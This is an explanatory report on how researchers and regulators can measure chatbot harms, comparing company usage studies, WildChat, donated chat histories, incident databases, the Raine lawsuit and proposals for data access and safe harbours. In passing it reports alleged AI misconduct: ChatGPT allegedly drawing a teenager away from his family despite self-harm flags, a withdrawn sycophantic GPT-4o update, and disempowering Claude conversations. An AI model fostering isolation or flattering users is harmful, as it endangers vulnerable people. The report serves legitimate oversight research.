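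OpenAI's post gives neither error rate and mentions no correction, but it compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the results. The 1.2 million figure is best read as a rough indication that the number of people is large. Trends are also uncertain, because OpenAI expects to revise its definitions and says future measurements may not be comparable.

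The same difficulty affects Sharma and colleagues' figures. They calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to one ordinary conversation in 2,000, about 50,000 of the 76,000 would be false alarms.

### Older maps of use

Earlier studies mostly describe what people use chatbots for. Tamkin and colleagues sorted a million Claude conversations and found that web and mobile app development made up over 10%. They also describe a study that identified 25 broad kinds of use in 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Sharma and colleagues cite Chatterji and colleagues' (2025) study of ChatGPT use as evidence that people rely on AI for help with decisions in their jobs.

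Finding out how people use an AI system can be the first step towards studying its harms. For example, in 2024 Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI identified 66 common uses of ChatGPT from 10,000 conversations, then studied bias in each.

### What the companies choose and what the logs omit

The company decides what to ask and when to publish. Anthropic says that studies by AI companies often answer the companies' own questions, which is one reason it has begun to let outsiders design studies with the same tool. OpenAI published its estimates of users in crisis in the post where it announced that a GPT-5 update had reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. Nothing suggests that the estimates are false, but readers learned the size of the problem when OpenAI could also report progress. OpenAI did not give starting rates for these reductions or for the later ones it reported.

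Excluding business customers matters more for some harms than others. Consumer conversations are a sensible place to look for emotional dependence. But neither Tamkin and colleagues' results nor Sharma and colleagues' would reveal a serious fault in a medical chatbot that another firm runs on Claude.

Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to studying one conversation at a time, so they could not track a user's gradual isolation. Their method might flag a conversation in which a man tells Claude that nobody else understands him, but it would not show that he had said the opposite eight weeks earlier.

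A usage log can show that two things occur together, but not that one caused the other. Sharma and colleagues found more potential for disempowerment in conversations with vulnerable users. Claude may respond worse to vulnerable people, or they may ask for advice on decisions where any answer carries more risk. A randomised trial can help separate such explanations because it assigns people at random to different ways of using the system. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab's 2025 work on the emotional use of ChatGPT combined a trial with an analysis of usage records, so it provides stronger evidence about causes than records alone.

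Outsiders cannot check the labels, and sometimes the company cannot either. Anthropic says that privacy rules prevented its staff from inspecting the data behind the API study by hand, though they tested the classifier on internal data where they could. In Sharma and colleagues' study, one version of Claude mostly classified conversations that users had with another version. If both versions tend to accept the same false claim, the classifying version will miss the error. A rival company's model might detect it, but Anthropic would have to send users' conversations to that company or run the rival model on Anthropic's own machines.

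People can also disagree about the right label. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether responses to people in distress were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. More access to the conversations would reveal such disagreements but wouldn't resolve them.

### Does this answer the charge of neglect?

Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them from the five companies they studied, but their count ended in March 2025. OpenAI has since measured emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and Anthropic has measured attachment and dependence in conversations with Claude.

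Companies have also published some unflattering results. Anthropic reported that users tend to like potentially disempowering conversations, and that these seemed to become more common around the time it released new models. OpenAI published figures implying that over a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, even though families were suing AI companies over suicides. Fear of lawsuits therefore does not suppress all such research, but outsiders do not know what the companies decided not to publish.

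The studies are much weaker evidence that companies know how often their products cause harm. Sharma and colleagues came closest, by estimating how many people acted on false beliefs or regretted what Claude had helped them do. OpenAI's figures describe people at risk, and Anthropic's agent study mostly describes behaviour and supervision. None of these studies estimates how many people followed a wrong answer about their health and became ill.

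## What can outsiders learn without the companies' records?

Researchers without access to a company's records can use public collections of chats, chat histories donated by users, databases of reported incidents, simulated users and court documents. Some of these sources cover one person's chats over months, which the companies' published studies have rarely done. None gives a reliable rate of harm, because the people and events in them are not a fair sample of AI users.

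### Public chat collections

The studies discussed here use WildChat more often than any other public collection. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share models and demonstrations. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree twice to let the researchers collect and publish what they wrote. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team gathered 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, which are a rough guide to the number of users. About 76% of the conversations were with GPT-3.5.

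Two software tools checked the messages for toxic content. At least one tool flagged 10.46% of the users' messages, but both flagged only 3.73%, so the result depends heavily on the tool. The share of toxic replies from the chatbots fell sharply after June 2023, which the team attributes mainly to an update of OpenAI's models. Outsiders can evidently detect some changes in a model's behaviour without the developer's help.

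The 10.46% is not an estimate for ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues warn that a chatbot without accounts may attract people who want to write things they would avoid writing elsewhere. A few persistent users can also inflate a count. One prompt designed to defeat the models' safeguards appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later and larger version of WildChat with Microsoft's private records of Bing Copilot, the chatbot in its search engine. It found that people's use of WildChat's free chatbot was not mostly casual. Even occasional users, those active on ten days or fewer, did a lot of programming and creative writing.

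| Subject of conversation | Occasional Copilot users | Occasional WildChat users |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Small talk | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Copilot is an imperfect comparison, since people probably look up more facts in a search engine's chatbot than in ChatGPT. Some of the gap may also come from how the researchers processed the two datasets. But the differences are large, and measuring them required a company's private records.

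WildChat also contains traffic that is hardly conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes of near-identical prompts late in the collection period, for jobs such as translation, apparently from people using the free chatbots as a programming interface. Their main analysis therefore excludes everything from September 2024 onwards, which also removes the newer models. Other researchers rely on the original release, which is older still. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) draws its 100,000 conversations from chats that ended almost two years before it appeared.

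Harms that develop slowly are especially hard to find in WildChat. Its conversations ran through OpenAI's API, so they show the models without ChatGPT's own memory features and instructions. Researchers can connect one person's conversations only through a scrambled version of the person's internet address, which may change when the person switches networks or may be shared by a whole office. After Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses that looked shared, they had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, or about 1.4 per address.

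Following individuals matters because a group's behavior can change when new people join, even if no existing member changes. Copilot's users as a whole wrote more complex messages and took on harder tasks during 2024, but Hicke and Tomlinson traced this mainly to new users with different habits. Changes within individuals were only about a third as large. A researcher who saw more dependence on a chatbot in this year's chats than in last year's could wrongly conclude that people were becoming more dependent, when the new users were already more dependent when they joined.

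Outsiders can study more models by pooling several collections of conversations. MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, a public platform that combines 85,633 conversations, including some with Claude and Gemini, from seven existing datasets. The people in these datasets agreed to share their chats, so the platform leaves out anyone who would never agree.

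### Donated histories

In data donation, users give researchers their chat histories, which can cover years. Researchers can also ask donors about their age, health or loneliness, which public collections of chats leave out.

Participants in *AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) shared their 2025 chatbot conversations and immediately received a report on their habits in return, like the yearly summaries that music services send listeners. The 82 participants, all US adults, contributed 48,495 conversations, an average of almost 600 each. Some patterns were consistent with relying too much on the chatbot, and heavier users had comparatively more reflective exchanges. The system removed identifying details and retained none of the data, but Fang and colleagues report that participants may still hesitate to share because they worry about privacy and being judged.

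The same offer attracted 52 people to *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of people who ask chatbots subjective personal questions. The results suggest that people increasingly delegate beliefs, judgements and decisions to AI. But the researchers chose participants who already used chatbots regularly for personal matters and had more than 50 past conversations, so the trend may not hold for other people.

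Larger studies lose many participants. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) began with 2,884 established ChatGPT users from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Only 767, or 27%, finished the study and donated their ChatGPT history. Some of the others may have dropped out for reasons unrelated to privacy. The researchers later went back to the 767 to compare their chats with records of their work on Prolific, and ended up with 425 histories.

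People who donate their chats may differ from other users in ways that matter for harm. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compares the two groups on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. The 237 donors were more likely to be single, to have used chatbots for a long time and to confide in them. The most intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to donate.

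Differences of this kind can badly distort a rate. If 10% of users are in distress and they donate twice as often as everyone else, about 18% of donors will be in distress. The absence of the most intensive users could instead make an estimate of harm too low. The Character.AI researchers adjusted their results with a statistical model of who donates, but such a model can only use what they asked about.

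The technical obstacles depend on how researchers collect the chats. *Beyond Red Teaming*, which researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics wrote for Tech Policy Press when ChatGPT had about 100 million users, considers browser plug-ins that copy each page as the participant uses it. These plug-ins are expensive to build, and capturing what people do on their phones is nearly impossible, particularly on iPhones. Each extra instruction also discourages people from taking part, which makes the sample worse.

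*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) shows how requirements for participants can limit a study. The researchers built a plug-in to ask people about a chatbot conversation, and to ask again when they later dealt with a related email. This is a clever way to learn what people did with the advice. But participants needed a personal computer, Chrome as their main browser and an active Gmail account, and the final sample was eight people over two weeks.

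The New York University researchers also say the legal status of scraping, the automatic copying of web pages, is unclear. Companies can threaten to sue researchers over a tool that consenting participants have installed, as happened when a team at the same university collected data on Facebook.

Users can ask the company for a copy of their history, which avoids the need for scraping. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers guided participants through a request under the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to their own data. This method covers conversations on phones as well as computers, provided the company stores them. The files can also contain the user's name, phone number and email address, which creates a privacy problem for the researchers. They required only the conversations and let participants decide whether to share the rest. Proposals to do this on a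 much larger scale would still have to account for who volunteers.

### Incident reports and the missing denominator

Two of the best-known incident databases are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both depend heavily on news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that this reliance favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or scattered harm.

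Even a complete list of reports would not show how much the system was used, which is needed to calculate a rate. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations in one year and the press reports 20 cases of harm. The next year it has 30 million conversations and 40 reported cases. Reports have doubled but use has tripled, so the rate has fallen from 2 reports per million conversations to about 1.3.

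That calculation assumes that the press reports the same share of cases each year. In full:

reports = conversations × harms per conversation × share of harms reported

If newspapers covered one in 10 cases in the first year but only one in 20 in the second, because the story was no longer new, the true number of harms rose from 200 to 800, and the rate rose from 20 to about 27 per million conversations. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the 40 reports alone whether the chatbot became safer or more dangerous.

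Counting the reports is difficult too. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left one case for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, 12 entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, almost all of them from two entries that described problems across whole platforms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has settled whether a failure that recurs counts as one incident or many. Some databases also include near misses, while others do not.

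Mengesha and colleagues then tried to estimate what share of chatbot conversations about self-harm got a bad response. They applied OpenAI's 0.15% estimate for suicidal planning or intent to the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that 2.4 million of these got a bad response in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, the number of bad responses rose by about 70%, while their share fell from 60% to 33%.

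This is a sensible way to set out the problem, but the answer is less independent of the companies than it looks. The falling share comes from OpenAI's own results on difficult self-harm conversations, which Mengesha and colleagues extended to every company's chatbot. OpenAI's hard test prompts have been a poor guide to the direction of change in real use. Mengesha and colleagues' own uncertainty calculation gives 59% weight to use growing while harm per conversation falls and about 10% to both growing, with the rest unclassifiable.

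Incident reports are still worth collecting because people notice things that software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Legal duties to report incidents could reduce the dependence on journalists, but a regulator would still need usage figures to calculate an incident rate.

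### Simulated users

A tester can also have one AI model play the user and talk to the chatbot being tested. This costs little, puts nobody at risk, and allows cleaner comparisons than real chat logs usually do. For example, the tester could simulate a thousand lonely teenagers who each talk to the chatbot for 60 evenings, then repeat the test with the chatbot's memory switched off. Because only the memory has changed, any difference in the chatbot's behaviour probably comes from the memory.

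The weakness of this method is that the teenagers are simulated. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the effects of technology, argues that the method depends on a large, untested assumption that models can accurately imitate human users. To test it, researchers would need to compare simulated conversations with a very large set of real ones, which they already lacked. They could use WildChat, but a simulated user who resembled a WildChat contributor might not resemble a lonely teenager.

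OpenAI's simulations of software tools became convincing only once the model doing the simulating had access to real records, and people are presumably harder to simulate than tools. A simulated user might stay patient when a real one would log off, or might never come to believe what the chatbot says, as a real user could. Simulations can show that a chatbot gives bad answers to a certain kind of user, but not how many such users exist or how the answers affect them.

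### The Raine case

Lawsuits sometimes reveal records that a company would not otherwise publish. Adam Raine, aged 16, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and their complaint quotes from months of his conversations. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, says the filings show ChatGPT changing from a homework assistant into a private confidant that discouraged him from talking to his family.

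The complaint contains numbers that no other outside source could supply. *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a newsletter by Orlins that strongly supports the family, reports the main allegations. ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. His use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to a few hundred in April, and the share about self-harm rose tenfold.

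If the flags are accurate, OpenAI's software detected the danger and the conversations continued anyway, which would be a failure to act on a warning. The count of 1,275 mentions is harder to interpret, because it would presumably include any replies urging Adam to call a suicide helpline, and OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company blames improper use that broke its terms of service, and says the complaint quotes selectively from the chats. According to OpenAI, Adam told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer called the response disturbing. The full logs are under seal, so outsiders cannot check whether either side quotes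 them fairly. The case appears to have had no verdict or settlement by October 2026, and the allegations remain unproven.

Even with the full logs, researchers could not tell what would have happened to Adam without ChatGPT. They also cannot tell from lawsuits how common such conversations are, because a case reaches court only after something terrible has happened and a family has found both the records and a lawyer. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, and Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced another three in October 2026, one over the death of Mathias Habib. Several similar complaints might reveal a shared pattern that researchers could look for elsewhere, but the number of lawsuits, like the number of news reports, lacks a denominator.

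### Which questions each source can answer

| Source | How often does harm occur? | To whom? | Over what time? | Why? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat collections | Only among contributors, and only if the harm is visible in the chat | Country and language, but seldom age or health | Mostly single conversations | They show what led up to a bad answer, but not what the user did next |
| Donated histories | Only among donors | Yes, if donors also complete a survey | Months or years | Partly, because researchers can ask donors what happened |
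| Incident databases | No, because the amount of use is unknown | Whatever the news report mentions | The dates of reported events | Sometimes, if someone has investigated |
| Simulated users | No, because the tester chooses the users | No real people take part | Any length, but invented | They can isolate the cause of a chatbot's behaviour, but not its effect on a person |
| Court filings | No | One person, in great detail | Months | Each side gives its own account |

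## What kinds of access have been proposed?

Public chats, donated histories and incident reports all lack a representative sample of users, which the companies' own records could provide. Proposals for opening those records differ in who would see them, how much detail they would see, and whether a company could refuse. The most ambitious plan would give outsiders continuous access to data from running systems. A more cautious approach would run researchers' queries on the records and return only the results, which would expose fewer conversations.

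### Three feeds and three tiers

Strauss and colleagues would apply their plan to high-risk uses of AI, without defining which uses those are. Each company would build a secure API that supplies approved outsiders with three streams of data:

- Event logs would summarise the system's activity, for example by counting conversations or blocked replies. The company would protect them with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no figure depends much on one person.
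- System traces would contain the inputs, outputs and safety interventions for individual requests.
- Manifests would list the model's version numbers, training methods and known limitations.

Outsiders could then connect a behaviour with its possible cause. If the traces showed a rise in dangerous health answers, a researcher could look in the manifest for the version that produced them. The AI Disclosures Project's summary of the plan adds relevant business metrics, which might show whether the same version kept people online for longer.

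The amount of data available would depend on who requested it. Verified academics would receive samples up to a fixed limit. Accredited auditors would see more, under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand records much as a court does with a subpoena. In the invented airline case, an academic might receive 5,000 traces without names, and an auditor might search every conversation that mentioned a refund. A regulator could order the airline to hand over the matching booking records.

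The AI Disclosures Project calls the plan a first pass, and large decisions remain open. Nobody has said who would accredit the auditors, who would pay them, or what auditors should do if they find a danger that a confidentiality agreement bars them from publishing. It is also unclear whether companies could decline to take part. Strauss and colleagues compare the plan to a banking rule that compels firms to share information, but they also want legal protection to encourage firms to participate, which suggests that taking part would be voluntary. Regulators would need a law to let them demand records, but companies could offer samples to academics now.

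The plan calls for privacy protection in all three streams but specifies a method only for the event logs, though most of the private material is in the traces.

### Asking users, or asking the company

*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, considered several ways to get access to the chat logs of popular consumer chatbots. Nicholas wanted lawmakers to know which risks actually occur. For example, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections after researchers found that leading chatbots often answered them incorrectly. Without knowing how many people had asked Gemini such questions, nobody could tell whether the block prevented more misinformation than political learning.

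One proposal is data donation with the company's help, through either a "Share your data with researchers" option in its product or an API that lets users authorise a transfer. This would be far easier for participants than a browser plug-in, but the company would control which data researchers received. It could release people's prompts without the model's replies, or only the last five conversations. Nicholas would let companies vet researchers and projects for privacy and security, but not demand final approval of a paper or block research that might harm the brand. He suggests that neutral third parties approve the projects.

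He also wants the law to protect researchers who collect chats with users' consent but without the company's. Facebook shut down a New York University project that gathered political advertisements this way, citing a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC said the settlement did not forbid the project and criticised Facebook for using the settlement as a pretext. An AI company could also cite privacy to block the collection of donated chats, and a researcher who can't afford a lawyer might give up before any agency responded.

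Companies could also publish transparency reports, in which they analyse their own records and release the results. Experts could choose the questions. For example, if someone became seriously ill after following a chatbot's advice, health officials might ask how many people use it to diagnose the same disease. Nicholas points out that the company might struggle to separate patients from people who are curious or testing the chatbot after seeing the news. OpenAI's 2025 estimates of users in crisis were a report of this kind. The company chose the method and outsiders could not check it, a weakness Nicholas had expected.

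Direct access would avoid both the self-selection of donors and the company's control over the results, but it would pose the greatest risk to privacy. Nicholas lists some ways to reduce that risk. Researchers could work in a "clean room", a monitored environment where they can analyse data without seeing or removing the raw records, or the company could run queries for them. In 2024 he thought it was an open question whether any of these would protect users well enough, so he recommended pilot programmes instead of a general right of access.

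Companies also have a commercial reason for caution. Nicholas describes a model that Berkeley researchers trained on 70,000 conversations shared by ChatGPT users. The model cost about $300 to train, and its developers estimated that it reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality. A company might therefore reasonably worry that a large research sample would help a competitor copy its product. Contracts and download limits would reduce this risk, but download limits can also make a sample too small to be useful.

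In 2026 the Center for Humane Technology called for a query system shared by all the leading AI companies, so that researchers could run the same query on each company's records and compare the results. Researchers usually need a contact inside a company even to ask for data. Their access lasts for a limited time, and they have to trust that the data are complete. Those who hope to get access again may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the company.

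A shared system could also make it easier for companies to agree to open their records. A company that opens its records alone may look more dangerous than a competitor that keeps them closed. If all of them take part, each one's bad results appear beside everyone else's. But the comparison would be fair only if the companies measured the same thing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on attachment to their chatbots, but they used different definitions and classifiers. A common way to send questions would not by itself make such answers comparable.

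The Center for Humane Technology concedes that this depends on the companies' willingness, so it also proposes a much larger version of WildChat, to which people could donate chats by pressing a button. The proposal is modeled on UK Biobank, which follows the health of half a million volunteers and lets approved researchers anywhere study the data. A donation system could start without the companies' cooperation, though it would miss anyone who refused to contribute.

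### What governments could request

Some useful questions can be answered without anyone outside the company reading a conversation. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) suggests that governments start with figures such as total use, use by industry and region, and service outages. Companies that build applications could also report what people use their products for and how often the model has access to tools such as a web browser.

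These figures could reveal risks that no single company's traces would show. If thousands of employers screened job applications with the same two or three systems, one bias could shut the same people out of work across an entire industry, but each employer's records would show only its own rejections. Stein and colleagues want governments to connect usage figures with incident reports and with evidence of wider effects, such as surveys of the people affected. Incident databases don't record how much AI systems are used, so adding usage figures could help researchers estimate how often harms occur.

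Governments could ask for the information or require it. Britain's Office for National Statistics does both in other industries. It receives aggregated data from payment companies, and a 2017 law allows it to make businesses answer surveys. Voluntary requests are faster and more flexible, but Stein and colleagues warn that they may produce a biased sample of companies. A firm with a serious problem has the most reason to decline. Compulsory requests usually need new legislation, and officials have to know what to ask for. Stein and colleagues recommend that officials request one figure, check whether it is useful, revise the request and repeat.

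This approach has two main limits. A count of medical conversations does not show whether the answers were correct. Also, no company has totals for open-weight models that people run on their own machines. Governments could still survey those users, as the US Census Bureau does with businesses, but the answers would come from memory instead of logs.

### Safe harbours for testers and for companies

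A safe harbour in AI research can protect either outsiders who test a system or companies that disclose their records. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) covers the testers. Leading companies' terms of service prohibited many of the methods researchers use to find faults, such as trying to bypass a model's safeguards. The paper reports account suspensions during public-interest work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but omits most of the details to protect the people involved. Its evidence comes from informal discussions among researchers who had gone ahead with such work. This leaves out anyone the rules had deterred, so the problem may have been larger than the paper shows.

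Some researchers have asked AI companies for two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. These rules would require researchers to report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for about 90 days. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, or at least give them a transparent way to appeal and restore accounts that the company had suspended by mistake.

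In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether research was done in good faith, so a researcher could follow the rules and still lose protection after an unwelcome finding. Longpre and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to justify their conduct to a court afterwards, and suggested that universities or other independent bodies approve access in advance. They cite a project in which the University of Michigan acted as the intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. A company could still weaken this arrangement by choosing only friendly intermediaries. Its promise also wouldn't protect researchers from criminal charges, which only governments can rule out.

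Over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 supporting the proposed safe harbour, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research*. OpenAI extended its own safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. In January 2026, HackerOne, which helps organisations find security flaws through outside testers, published a standard version that its customers can adopt (HackerOne 2026). Adopters agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support a researcher if someone else sues over authorised work. The framework is voluntary, as CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* notes, and covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls.

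None of this opens usage records. Longpre and colleagues' rules forbid researchers to intentionally access other people's data. A tester who came across private chats would have to stop, report the flaw and delete any copies. Deeper access for evaluators doesn't open usage records either. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies what testers may need by their access to the model, their information about it and the time they have. A tester could have the highest level of all three without seeing any customer's questions.

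Strauss and colleagues want a safe harbour for companies that would limit their liability for what the records reveal. Its scope would be hard to settle. The Raine family's lawsuit, for example, cites self-harm flags from OpenAI's own monitoring. If a company disclosed such flags to researchers and the law then kept them out of court, the safe harbour would protect the company by depriving families like the Raines of evidence. A narrower law could protect the act of sharing while leaving the company responsible for any harm the records revealed. That would be fairer to victims, but companies would still face the risk that worries them most.

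### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who gets in | What they see | Who decides | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues: tiered disclosure | Verified academics, accredited auditors and regulators | Event logs, traces and manifests, in different depths | Unsettled for academics and auditors; regulators use their own powers | For regulators' demands; unclear for the rest |
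| Nicholas: donation tools | Vetted researchers | Chats that users choose to share | Users, after the company or a neutral body approves the project | No, though the law would protect donation |
| Nicholas: transparency reports | Everyone | Summary figures | The company, with advice from experts | No, but governments would encourage them |
| Nicholas: direct access | Approved researchers | Protected chat logs or the results of queries | Mostly the company, during pilots | No |
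| Center for Humane Technology: shared queries | Researchers | Comparable data from several companies | The companies would have to agree on rules | No |
| Stein and colleagues: government monitoring | Governments, and outside researchers with their support | Usage figures linked to incidents and effects | Governments | Either |
| Longpre and colleagues: safe harbours | Good-faith testers | The system's responses to their own tests | Independent reviewers beforehand, or a court afterwards | No |

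Several of these kinds of access could operate together. A government could collect basic figures from every large company, while researchers used a query system to answer detailed questions and studied donated chats to answer questions about people's lives.

### One study through the tiers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new version of a chatbot made its heavy users more emotionally reliant on it. According to OpenAI's figures, the rate of undesirable replies concerning emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 when GPT-5.4 replaced its predecessor. This increase does not show whether heavy users received more of these replies or became more reliant.

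A researcher studying an update's effect on heavy users would first have to define that group, for example as the 5% of users who sent the most messages in the four weeks before the update. If she chose the heaviest users afterwards, the group would include people who became heavy users because of the new version, which would distort the comparison.

Researchers could use the event logs to check whether these users wrote more messages, or wrote later at night, after the update. The added noise would hardly affect the result for a group of a million people. But people can use a chatbot more without coming to rely on it. A student might use one every evening in the week before an exam, then stop once the exam is over.

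A researcher could use the manifest to see when the model version changed, but the manifest Strauss and colleagues describe would not necessarily include changes to the system prompt. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it changed the system prompt the night before it began restoring the older model. A manifest that listed only model versions would omit the prompt change, so the researcher might attribute any improvement to the older model.

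For reliance itself she would need the traces, where a user might write that nobody else understands him. Here the limit on academic samples could defeat the study. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates of a problem under the old and new versions, the number of replies she needs from each version is roughly:

n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold for false alarms. With OpenAI's two rates, n is about 92,000. A sample of 10,000 replies from each version would contain only about one undesirable reply from the old version and three from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The problem may be more common among heavy users, which would reduce n, but replies to the same person tend to resemble one another, which would increase it.

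To compare the same people before and after an update, a researcher would also need the traces to include a lasting code for each user. The proposals disagree about whether to provide one. Nicholas leaves information about users, including identifiers, out of his report because of the risk that someone could work out who they are. The Center for Humane Technology wants researchers to be able to follow an anonymised user across sessions, because some harms appear only over time. Both concerns are valid, since forty linked conversations are much better evidence of growing reliance than one, but also make the person much easier to recognise.

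Even with linked traces, the researcher could mistake a seasonal change for an effect of the new version, since people may rely on a chatbot more in December whichever version they have. She could separate the two if the company had first given the new version to a random group of users. Suppose the share of heavy users showing signs of reliance rose from 2.0% to 3.1% among those with the new version, and from 2.0% to 2.6% among those who still had the old one. The new version would then account for about 0.5 percentage points of the increase, less than half of the 1.1-point rise she would have reported without a comparison group. Traces might show who had which version, but only the company's own records would show that it had assigned the versions at random.

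The tiers would allow different studies. An academic with a capped sample could develop a method for recognising reliance and test it against human judgement. An auditor could apply that method to every heavy user's conversations but might not be free to publish the result. A regulator could also demand the company's A/B test data and ask what staff knew before they released the update to everyone.

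These feeds would not show whether users became lonelier, slept less or stopped seeing friends. A person who disappears from the logs may have recovered, moved to another chatbot or died. *Supplementary Report* (2026), a review of AI chatbots, finds growing evidence that chatbot use is correlated with emotional harm, but little evidence connecting particular design features with harm across a population. Measuring reliance only by what people typed would not fill that gap.

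A researcher could invite a random selection of heavy users to answer monthly questions about loneliness and health, and to let her link their answers to their chats. This improves on ordinary data donation because the company's logs cover everyone, so she could check whether the people who agreed had used the chatbot differently from those who refused, and adjust for any difference. She still couldn't rule out that those who refused were lonelier in ways the logs don't show.

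### Banks, swaps and medicines

Supporters of access often point to industries that already share sensitive data. Strauss and colleagues compare their plan to the suspicious activity reports that US banks must file with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a government agency, when they detect transactions that may involve crime. The law protects banks and their staff from civil liability for reports they make in good faith, punishes them for failing to report, and forbids anyone to reveal that a report exists.

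That secrecy makes the system a poor model for outside research, and academics have no part in it. The system does show that a government can require private companies to hand over sensitive records and protect those companies when they do, which supports the regulator's tier. But the protection is narrow, covering only the act of reporting. A bank also usually reports what its customers may have done, while an AI company would be disclosing faults in its own product. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a duty to tell the authorities about a user who seemed to be planning an attack.

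Strauss and colleagues' other financial comparison is with trade data, and they cite a 2012 US rule on the public reporting of swaps. A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed rate of interest for a variable one. The rule is meant to make the data public, so the comparison does support access beyond the regulator. But swap reports are much alike, each with a price, an amount and a date, and the price is just as useful without the parties' names. If a company removes the user's name from a conversation about a divorce, the town, the judge and the children's illnesses may still identify her. If it removes those too, the researcher may no longer understand the advice. The comparison works for version numbers and counts of use, which are a small part of what they want to share.

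Sentinel, the US Food and Drug Administration's system for monitoring drug safety, offers a better model. As the Center for Humane Technology describes it, confidential health data stay with hospitals and insurers, and researchers submit a query and receive only the answer. A similar system for AI could show how reliance on AI had changed among heavy users without releasing any conversations. Anthropic ran a similar pilot that kept the raw conversations on its own servers and gave outside researchers only aggregated results.

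Sentinel is the closest fit of the three, but the fit is imperfect for two reasons. Hospitals and insurers don't make the drugs under investigation, so they have little reason to hide a side effect. An AI company answering questions about its own chatbot would have more reason to hide harm, so someone independent would need to check that the query had run on all the relevant records. Health records can also show both the prescription and the later illness, while a chatbot's logs usually show only how the chatbot was used, not what happened to the user afterward. A full counterpart to Sentinel would have to link the company's records to medical records, which would help researchers but raise serious privacy concerns.

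### Would it take "minimal effort"?

Strauss and colleagues argue that most of the technology for outside access already exists. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does and sending the records elsewhere. LangSmith, Langfuse and Weights & Biases make tools for monitoring AI products. All four, according to the paper, have converged on traces in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of data. Strauss and colleagues say companies could add fields specific to language models and open the result to outsiders "with minimal effort". They also suggest a reference standard similar to SOC 2, which auditors use to check how service companies protect their customers' data.

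A common format would help. If every company recorded the model version and the filter's decision under the same labels, a researcher could write one program instead of five. The format would also help researchers join the airline's half of a trace to the developer's. For manifests and simple counts, "minimal effort" may be about right, since companies already publish documents about their models and count their users.

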